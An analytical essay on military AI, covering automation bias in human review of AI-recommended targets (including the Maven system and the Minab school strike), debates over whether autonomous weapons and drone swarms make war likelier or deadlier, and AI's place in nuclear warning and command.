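Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Someone who approves an attack on a bus because the software labelled it a missile launcher has made an error of commission. An error of omission happens when someone fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an officer doesn't look for civilians.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Correcting the opposite failure, accepting advice when it is wrong, can easily make this one worse, and vice versa. An officer told to be more sceptical may reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

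Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of the wrong ones but also rejects 180 of the 900 valid ones. The approved targets still include 20 errors. The mistaken rejections matter too, because a rocket launcher that is spared can keep firing at a city.

Now suppose the commander wants faster results and cuts the review from ten minutes per target to one. The reviewer has time to notice only the obvious mistakes, and so catches 30 of the 100 errors and rejects 5% of the good recommendations.

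| Review of 1,000 recommendations | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets approved | Valid targets lost | Wrong share of approved targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
| Ten minutes each | 20 | 720 | 180 | 2.7% |
| One minute each | 70 | 855 | 45 | 7.6% |

The shorter review may look better to the commander because it immediately yields 135 more valid targets, while the 50 extra errors may not come to light for weeks, if ever. The commander will probably also use the time saved to have more recommendations reviewed. Reviewers can now get through 10,000 in the hours that 1,000 used to take, and at the shorter review's error rate they would approve 700 wrong targets instead of 20.

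Better software does not necessarily solve the problem, because people who rarely see a system fail tend to stop checking it. In a 2016 research review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new version of the targeting software makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, one-fifth as many as before. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only two of them, 18 wrong targets are still approved, almost as many as under the careful ten-minute review.

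Relying on human approval to catch errors assumes that the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. Someone who checks a recommendation against the same outdated map the software used will miss the errors in that map, however long the review lasts.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

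After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten pictures with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

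People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

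However, changing an answer on the AI's advice is not always a mistake. Someone who wrongly calls a plane friendly and then accepts a correction has used the AI well, and the curve combines such cases with the harmful ones. Among people who did badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. So the curve shows who relies on AI more, which is only indirect evidence of who relies on it too much.

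In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed that problem by separating right advice from wrong. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture.

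Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). By the study's measure, the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

These percentages are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the trials with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. In those trials, the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The smaller denominator accounts for most of the increase, since 20 errors in about 258 trials is 7.8% before any adjustment.

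The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But cadets received AI advice in about 44% of 2,360 rounds, and half of those rounds would be about 519, very close to the 516 trials in the analysis. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who identified the plane correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer counts as having rejected good advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be far lower than 44%, and the study gives little reason to think that aversion is the more common failure.

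The lower rate of automation bias among cadets looks more solid. Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military training and education about AI explain it. The cadets' response to testing supports this. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

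Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising planes. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the full explanation. But knowledge of AI made no significant difference in the same analysis, which casts doubt on the idea that teaching people about AI protects them from its mistakes.

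The test differed greatly from work in a targeting cell. The cadets were students, not officers in combat, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The data on the public date from 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. The test could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after advice arrived. No participant spent months with a system that was nearly always right, which is the condition most likely to make people careless.

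### The Vincennes, Patriot and Lavender

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing while members of the crew reported it descending.

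The opposite failure occurred with the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing its two crew. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification systems, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

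A general instruction to trust or distrust the system could not have prevented all three disasters, because more trust in the machine might have saved the airliner and less might have saved the three airmen. The cases also don't show how often people fail, because there is no accident to investigate when an officer correctly overrules a machine.

During Israel's war in Gaza, the time people spent reviewing machine-recommended targets became a public controversy. The Israeli military used two systems, Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which searches data on large numbers of people for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers as saying that they often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the magazine, they knew that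 Lavender was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

The Israeli military denied that account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. On their reading, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept.

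The public evidence does not establish how long the reviews took. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem lies higher up the chain of command. A commander who accepts any target with a confidence score of at least 80% accepts that up to a fifth of them may be wrong, even if the scores are accurate. A reviewer could apply that rule carefully, without automation bias, and still approve those targets, so better training for reviewers would not prevent the errors.

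### Maven in the Iran war

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, allows far fewer people to do targeting work. Before the war with Iran, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to a study that Kahn and colleagues cite. In a March 2026 video, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how the software identifies possible targets and queues them for leaders to consider, ABC 17 News reported. Staff had previously done this work across eight or nine separate systems.

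US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and a total of 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

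A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how long people spent approving each target. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. To judge the reviews, outsiders would need to know how many people did them, how long each review took and how many recommendations the reviewers rejected. The Pentagon does not seem to have published any of this.

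Retired general Joseph Votel, who once commanded US forces in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up, which would make Deptula's distinction less clear.

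Meanwhile, the Pentagon had cut the staff who could have provided a separate check. A programme launched in 2022 called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks more closely before an attack. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the team working to reduce civilian harm at Central Command, which runs the Iran war, shrank from ten people to one. With fewer people checking more recommendations, each target gets less scrutiny, even without automation bias.

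### The Minab school strike

Missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

At least one US missile struck the school, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided munitions that had not gone astray, so the fatal mistake probably came when someone chose the building as a target. By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its inquiry's findings.

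The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base, but satellite images show that a wall appeared between them between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. The school had its own website. American intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, according to officials cited in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, similarly reports that an analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not exchange information.

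Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike differ. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and old data. Reviewers who did not compare current satellite pictures with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. According to Chennamkulath, Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's investigators had found heavy reliance on AI, compressed timelines and outdated intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then.

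These accounts are compatible. Most likely, people failed to update a database, Maven used the old entry to recommend the site as a target, and someone approved the recommendation without seeing the evidence that the site had become a school. If so, the error began with people, but AI helped it lead to a strike, and the pace of the campaign left less time for anyone to catch it. The evidence for Maven's role still comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry.

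Nobody can say whether the United States would have struck the school without AI. Old data have caused such mistakes without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, mistook the building for a Yugoslav military office. The bombing damaged relations between two nuclear powers. Lawfare argues that AI makes this kind of error more dangerous because it lets bad data produce bad results much faster and on a much larger scale.

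In the easy rounds of the West Point study, participants could look harder at the picture and overrule bad advice. In the Minab strike, however, a reviewer may have seen only background information that agreed with the recommendation, because both came from the same faulty record. Even a fully alert reviewer could have approved the strike on that basis.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares old and new satellite images could well have found the wall and the playground in Minab. But it would also make new errors of omission possible, because busy officers may treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to attack.

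### The September hearing and the missing tests

Witnesses warned Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, because the technology is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while reducing the time available to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics stressed the concern extends beyond weapons that choose their own targets to ordinary decision-support software. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises.

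The experiments give that warning some support, but no one has shown how often reviewers in a real campaign miss the machine's mistakes. Poor records are one obstacle to measuring this. Tech Policy Press reported that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that tests of the software alone reveal little about how people work with AI under stress, time pressure and orders. A better test would plant known errors in a realistic exercise and count how many the staff catch, and how many valid targets they reject, as the pace rises. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. A military version would also need to plant some errors in the underlying databases,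 since reviewers who catch every mislabelled truck on a screen might still approve a strike on a school that every record lists as a naval base.

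## Whether autonomous weapons make war likelier or deadlier

Autonomous weapons could make governments more willing to fight, or make wars harder to stop, even if officers caught every wrong target. Critics worry about the falling political risk of starting a war, how fast rival machines react to each other, how many people cheap swarms could kill, and the spread of the weapons to small states and armed groups. Supporters argue that the weapons could make wars rarer and less deadly.

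No army is known to have fought a war mainly with autonomous weapons, so both sides of the debate rely heavily on wargames and on experience with remotely piloted drones.

### Drone war in Ukraine

Most of that experience now comes from Ukraine. President Zelensky said in July that the country makes 10 million drones a year and aims to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). By October, deliveries to the defence ministry were almost 3.7 times the 2025 level (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

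ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the Ukrainian military's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones since January, or about 1,000 a day. Ukraine has an interest in reporting a high figure. Russia is expanding its drone arsenal too. Zelensky, citing captured internal documents, said it plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, 2026).

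None of these figures is specific to autonomous weapons. As far as is publicly known, a pilot still picks the target for most of the drones, and neither army publishes how many drones pick their own.

### Fewer dead soldiers and more wars

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that these weapons will make war more frequent:

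1. Governments hold back from war partly because their own soldiers would die and people at home would object.
2. Autonomous weapons can take over much of the soldiers' work, so fewer of them die.
3. Starting a war therefore costs a government less politically.
4. Governments will start more wars against weak opponents and risk more small clashes with strong ones, and some of those clashes will grow.
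5. The additional wars may do more harm than the weapons prevent in each one.

The argument applies even if the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers would, and it gets stronger as the weapons improve. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a weak state that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead.

Remotely piloted drones are the nearest thing to a test, because they also keep their operators out of danger. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews research that found American presidents, officials and voters more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. The United States carried out several hundred drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and it seems very unlikely that it would have sent pilots or commandos into the country so often. The third premise therefore looks sound for small uses of force,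 but drone strikes are too different from an invasion to provide much evidence about large wars.

The war in Ukraine is evidence against the premise that autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of danger, at least where both armies have the technology. Soldiers still hold the ground there, and enemy drones attack them. Russia has also kept fighting despite enormous losses, so whether casualties deter a government from war depends on how far it has to answer to its people. The argument that these weapons make war likelier by reducing casualties fits a rich democracy attacking a weak state from a distance much better than a war between great powers.

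If drones doubled the number of serious crises but made each crisis less than half as likely to end in a catastrophic war, the overall risk of catastrophic war from these crises would fall.

### Escalation at machine speed

The next argument would apply even to governments that want peace:

1. Rivals allow automated systems to respond to an attack without waiting for a person, because the slower side may lose.
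2. One side's response can trigger a response from the other side's systems.
3. Neither side can test its software against the software its rival will really use, so nobody knows how the two will behave together.
4. An accident or a misread signal can therefore set off a chain of attacks before people understand what is happening.
5. By the time they do, soldiers have died, and stopping looks like weakness.

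People who make this argument usually point to the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. According to the joint inquiry by the two American market regulators, an investment fund started a program that sold stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level and regained most of the loss within minutes. Each program worked roughly as its owner had designed it to, and the owners of the trading programs did not want a crash.

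The analogy does not extend to the recovery. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In a clash between two navies, no outside body has the power to halt both sides, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

Other differences make a "flash war" less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs exchange orders in milliseconds, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. Forces also fire less as they take damage and run out of missiles. Machine-speed escalation is therefore most plausible in cyberattacks, jamming and missile defence, and between ships or swarms that are already close together.

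Speed alone doesn't make an exchange of fire grow. If each side's software answers every shot with 1.2 shots on average and takes five seconds to do so, the twentieth response, 100 seconds after the first shot, consists of about 38 shots. If it answers with only 0.8 shots on average, the exchange soon dies out, even at the same speed. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop the growth. If one side answers each shot with 1.5 shots on average and the other with 0.6, each full round multiplies the fire by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6), so it slowly fades.

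Experts in a tabletop game run by the Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion about accidents between drones or crewless ships. They thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to or broke its word, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. Such rules are hard to put into practice because captains will know that a ship restrained by its software may lose the immediate fight.

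### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, built a wargame around this danger. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all of them used AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published a move-by-move account of the game in 2020.

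First, an American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, to little effect. American and Japanese warships then exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine in response. China fired missiles at both fleets, causing more casualties, and the allies withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

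RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. The order of moves suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. AI had contributed a blockade that the allies couldn't interpret, and China had attacked crewless targets that probably seemed low-risk, before the allies themselves decided to sink the submarine. Yuna Wong, who led the project, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths turned it into a different game.

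RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but this difference also let China set the pace. A single game with no comparison group can show that such a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the players would have done better without AI.

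Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, has used many more players. People such as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played her 2018 nuclear crisis game 115 times, according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, republished by Reader Supported News. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) analysed the game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They varied whether a team had a cyberweapon against its rival's nuclear command, and whether its own command was similarly vulnerable.

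Teams that knew of their own weakness showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first. Teams that had the cyberweapon posed the greater danger, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Weakness also led some teams to pass launch authority down the chain of command or automate it. The game wasn't about autonomous weapons, but it supports the first premise of the machine-speed argument, since leaders who feared being cut off from their forces were more willing to let machines act for them.

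In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese general in the autumn of 2025 in a more recent Hoover game, which dealt directly with military AI. The Chinese side chose a cautious approach, but its AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people. American politicians demanded revenge, the US Navy began joint patrols with Taiwan's, and China and the United States were soon close to war. The accident was scripted, so the game can help researchers study how people react to such a malfunction but not how often one would happen.

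In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised controlled trial, varying how much AI the rival great power used. *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies, which generally combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This is some evidence against the idea that a rival's AI frightens leaders into rash decisions. The trial provides little evidence about the machine-speed argument, because it examined how people respond to a rival's AI and not what happens when two automated forces meet.

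### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some campaigners describe swarms of small armed drones as a new weapon of mass destruction. The argument, which draws partly on figures from the physicist Anthony Aguirre that Maas and colleagues discuss, runs as follows:

1. A drone costing as little as $100 could carry enough explosive to kill one person.
2. Once the drones find their own targets, an attacker needs no pilots, so a few people can launch any number of them.
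3. The number of victims therefore depends mainly on money. If half the drones succeed and delivery doubles the price, 100,000 casualties cost $40 million.
4. Builders need no uranium or other tightly controlled material.
5. Swarms could therefore kill as many people as a nuclear weapon and be easier to obtain.

Maas and colleagues see several barriers to mass killing with drone swarms. States that already have nuclear weapons would gain little, since those weapons are relatively cheap. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads about $48.5 million. Insect-sized drones lack the power, range and payload to do much more than scout. For larger drones, an attacker would need factories to make them and a way to get them to the victims. A terrorist group would struggle to prepare an attack on that scale unnoticed. Maas and colleagues accept that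 a swarm might match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they think a death toll of a million or more is unlikely in the near term.

Ukraine's drone production has since removed much of the supply barrier. Maas and colleagues relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones for military use over ten years. Ukraine now reports making more than that combined total in four days. At Aguirre's success rate, a million casualties would take 2 million drones, about ten weeks of Ukraine's output.

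But that success rate looks far too high for a defended target. At its 2026 pace, Ukraine makes roughly 27 drones for every Russian casualty it attributes to drones. At that ratio, a million casualties would take 27 million drones, nearly three years of Ukraine's output, and many of the casualties would be wounded rather than dead. The comparison is rough, because many of the drones scout, attack vehicles or sit in storage. Soldiers also have jammers and trenches, which people in a city would lack, although most could go indoors once an attack began.

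Delivery remains a serious barrier. For Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing to smuggle 117 drones close to Russian airfields by truck. An attack with 2 million drones would require delivering about 17,000 times as many. The second premise does not hold either while most drones still need a pilot to choose the target.

An attack that kills tens of thousands of people therefore seems possible for a state that has mobilised its industry, but a swarm that kills on a global scale still seems remote. Maas and colleagues identify less explored dangers, including drones that spread chemical or biological agents, attacks on nuclear power stations, and genocide. The first two would require far fewer drones and might not require autonomy.

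### The spread to small states and armed groups

Nuclear weapons have stayed in the hands of nine states, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think autonomous weapons will spread much further:

1. The key ingredient is software, which people can copy cheaply, and much of it is already public.
2. The weapons run on modest chips. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms, uses a computer with about one forty-eighth of the performance at which US export controls applied in 2023.
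3. Many civilian companies employ engineers with the necessary skills.
4. Controls on advanced chips or AI research will therefore not keep the weapons from spreading.
5. As more governments and groups get them, more will be able to start or widen a war.

Simpler drones are already widespread. About 100 countries have military drones, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). Maas and colleagues note that armed groups in the Yemen conflict have used drones against oil pipelines and airports. Simmons-Edler and colleagues counted at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, though makers are often vague about how much these weapons do on their own.

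Maas and colleagues expected the cost of computing and the shortage of experts to slow the spread of military AI. These limits apply to the largest AI models, but a drone can recognise a truck with a small one. A better reply is that an armed group that copies a targeting program may still be unable to build 27,000 drones a day, as Ukraine says it does, or to keep changing them as the enemy finds new ways to jam them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect military training data to be the main limit, and armies at war have much more of it.

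The spread of autonomous weapons will therefore lead to many more small attacks long before it produces many capable robot armies. If those attacks lead to catastrophe, it will probably be because a state blames the wrong attacker. If unidentified drones damaged a nuclear power's bomber base during a crisis with a rival, its leaders might have only hours to decide whether the rival or a third party had sent them.

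### The case that autonomous weapons lower the risk

Supporters of autonomous weapons first point to their precision. Cheap one-way drones can now strike with accuracy that once required a cruise missile, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls this combination of low cost and accuracy "precise mass", according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won*. An accurate weapon can carry a smaller charge and endanger fewer bystanders. This helps only if the attacker has chosen the right target, and accurate weapons can also threaten forces that a rival regards as vital. For example, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked airfields that housed bombers able to carry nuclear weapons.

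The second claim is that cheap weapons protect weak states. A crewed Chinese J-20 costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, according to a RAND study that ScienceBlog summarises, so a defender need not match an invader plane for plane. Cheap drones along the border could also make an invader's losses outweigh its gains. But the invader can buy drones too. Ukraine's drones have helped it hold off a larger army, but *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia stepped up its own drone attacks while Ukraine developed interceptor drones to stop them. The effect on deterrence depends on which side gains more, and that may change from year to year.

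The third claim, that losing a machine leaves room to de-escalate, has the best evidence. Lin-Greenberg put 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell during a crisis between two fictional states. In every game a missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to propose a response.

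None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending a strike would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

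Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Real cases fit this pattern. In 2015 Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone, but when Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys. In 2019 the United States answered Iran's destruction of a $130 million drone with a cyberattack. The pattern has exceptions. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, President Nixon sent a large naval force but did not strike.

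The same restraint may encourage more attacks on drones, since the attacker expects to get away with it. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, Dizikes notes, but nobody tried to shoot down the three Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. In RAND's game, one attack on a crewless target followed another until the allies sank a crewed submarine. The two studies are compatible, because Lin-Greenberg's teams faced a single loss and RAND's players faced several.

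The drones in Lin-Greenberg's study also had human pilots. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone, its owner can call the attack a malfunction, which might give both sides a way to avoid escalation. The victim may not believe this explanation, especially if governments have used it as an excuse before.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. According to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and counter-drone defences as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare.

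The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that requires the Pentagon to choose a commander by January 7 and the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Setting up the command requires legislation, although the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means forcing an enemy to spend more than the United States does.

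The plan is good evidence that a major power means to field cheap machines in large numbers, which is a premise of the arguments about swarms and about lower risk to soldiers. It is much weaker evidence that the United States will take people out of decisions to attack, because the memo is mostly about organisation and staffing, and the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons still applies. The argument that war becomes likelier when fewer soldiers are at risk will be stronger if the machines go on missions that would otherwise endanger American soldiers.

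Machine-speed escalation depends more on commanders' orders than on new weapons. Most of the conditions for it could be met with existing weapons if American and Chinese ships met at close range with their defences in automatic mode.

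## AI in nuclear warning, command and targeting

If a clash between American and Chinese ships led to a global catastrophe, it would most likely do so by escalating to nuclear war. AI could change the chance of such escalation at many points before anyone decides to launch. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, finds no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and several nuclear powers have pledged to leave it to humans. But a leader can make the decision and still depend entirely on a machine. In Lin's example, software processes all the satellite and radar data and presents only a confident recommendation.

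Maas and colleagues describe six pathways by which AI could raise nuclear risk. Governments could automate launch decisions or the choice of targets. AI could leave people less time to decide. It could fail in systems that nuclear command depends on, such as power grids. It could surround leaders with false information, help attackers break into command networks, or upset the balance between nuclear forces, for example by finding submarines. A June 2025 paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concentrates on AI in non-nuclear forces, whose effects on nuclear risk researchers have studied less.

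### From sensor to launch order

The Congressional Research Service reports that, by some estimates, American nuclear command and control consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Russian land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the US response would run roughly as follows.

1. **Detection.** Satellites see the heat of the launches, and radars pick up the missiles later in flight.
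2. **Assessment.** Crews in warning centres compare the sources and judge whether the attack is real.
3. **Briefing.** Senior commanders explain the president's options and their likely consequences.
4. **Decision.** The president alone decides, and does not have to consult anyone.
5. **Launch.** Officers check that the order is genuine and send it to the crews. The launch process takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

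The United States would have to complete all five steps within the half hour to fire its land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three minutes at best. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, which might leave almost no time to decide.

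American policy also allows a president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* The pressure to launch quickly comes largely from the missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where they are. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) concluded that forces and communications better able to survive an attack would ease that pressure. They still opposed giving up the option of a quick launch, because it complicates an enemy's plans.

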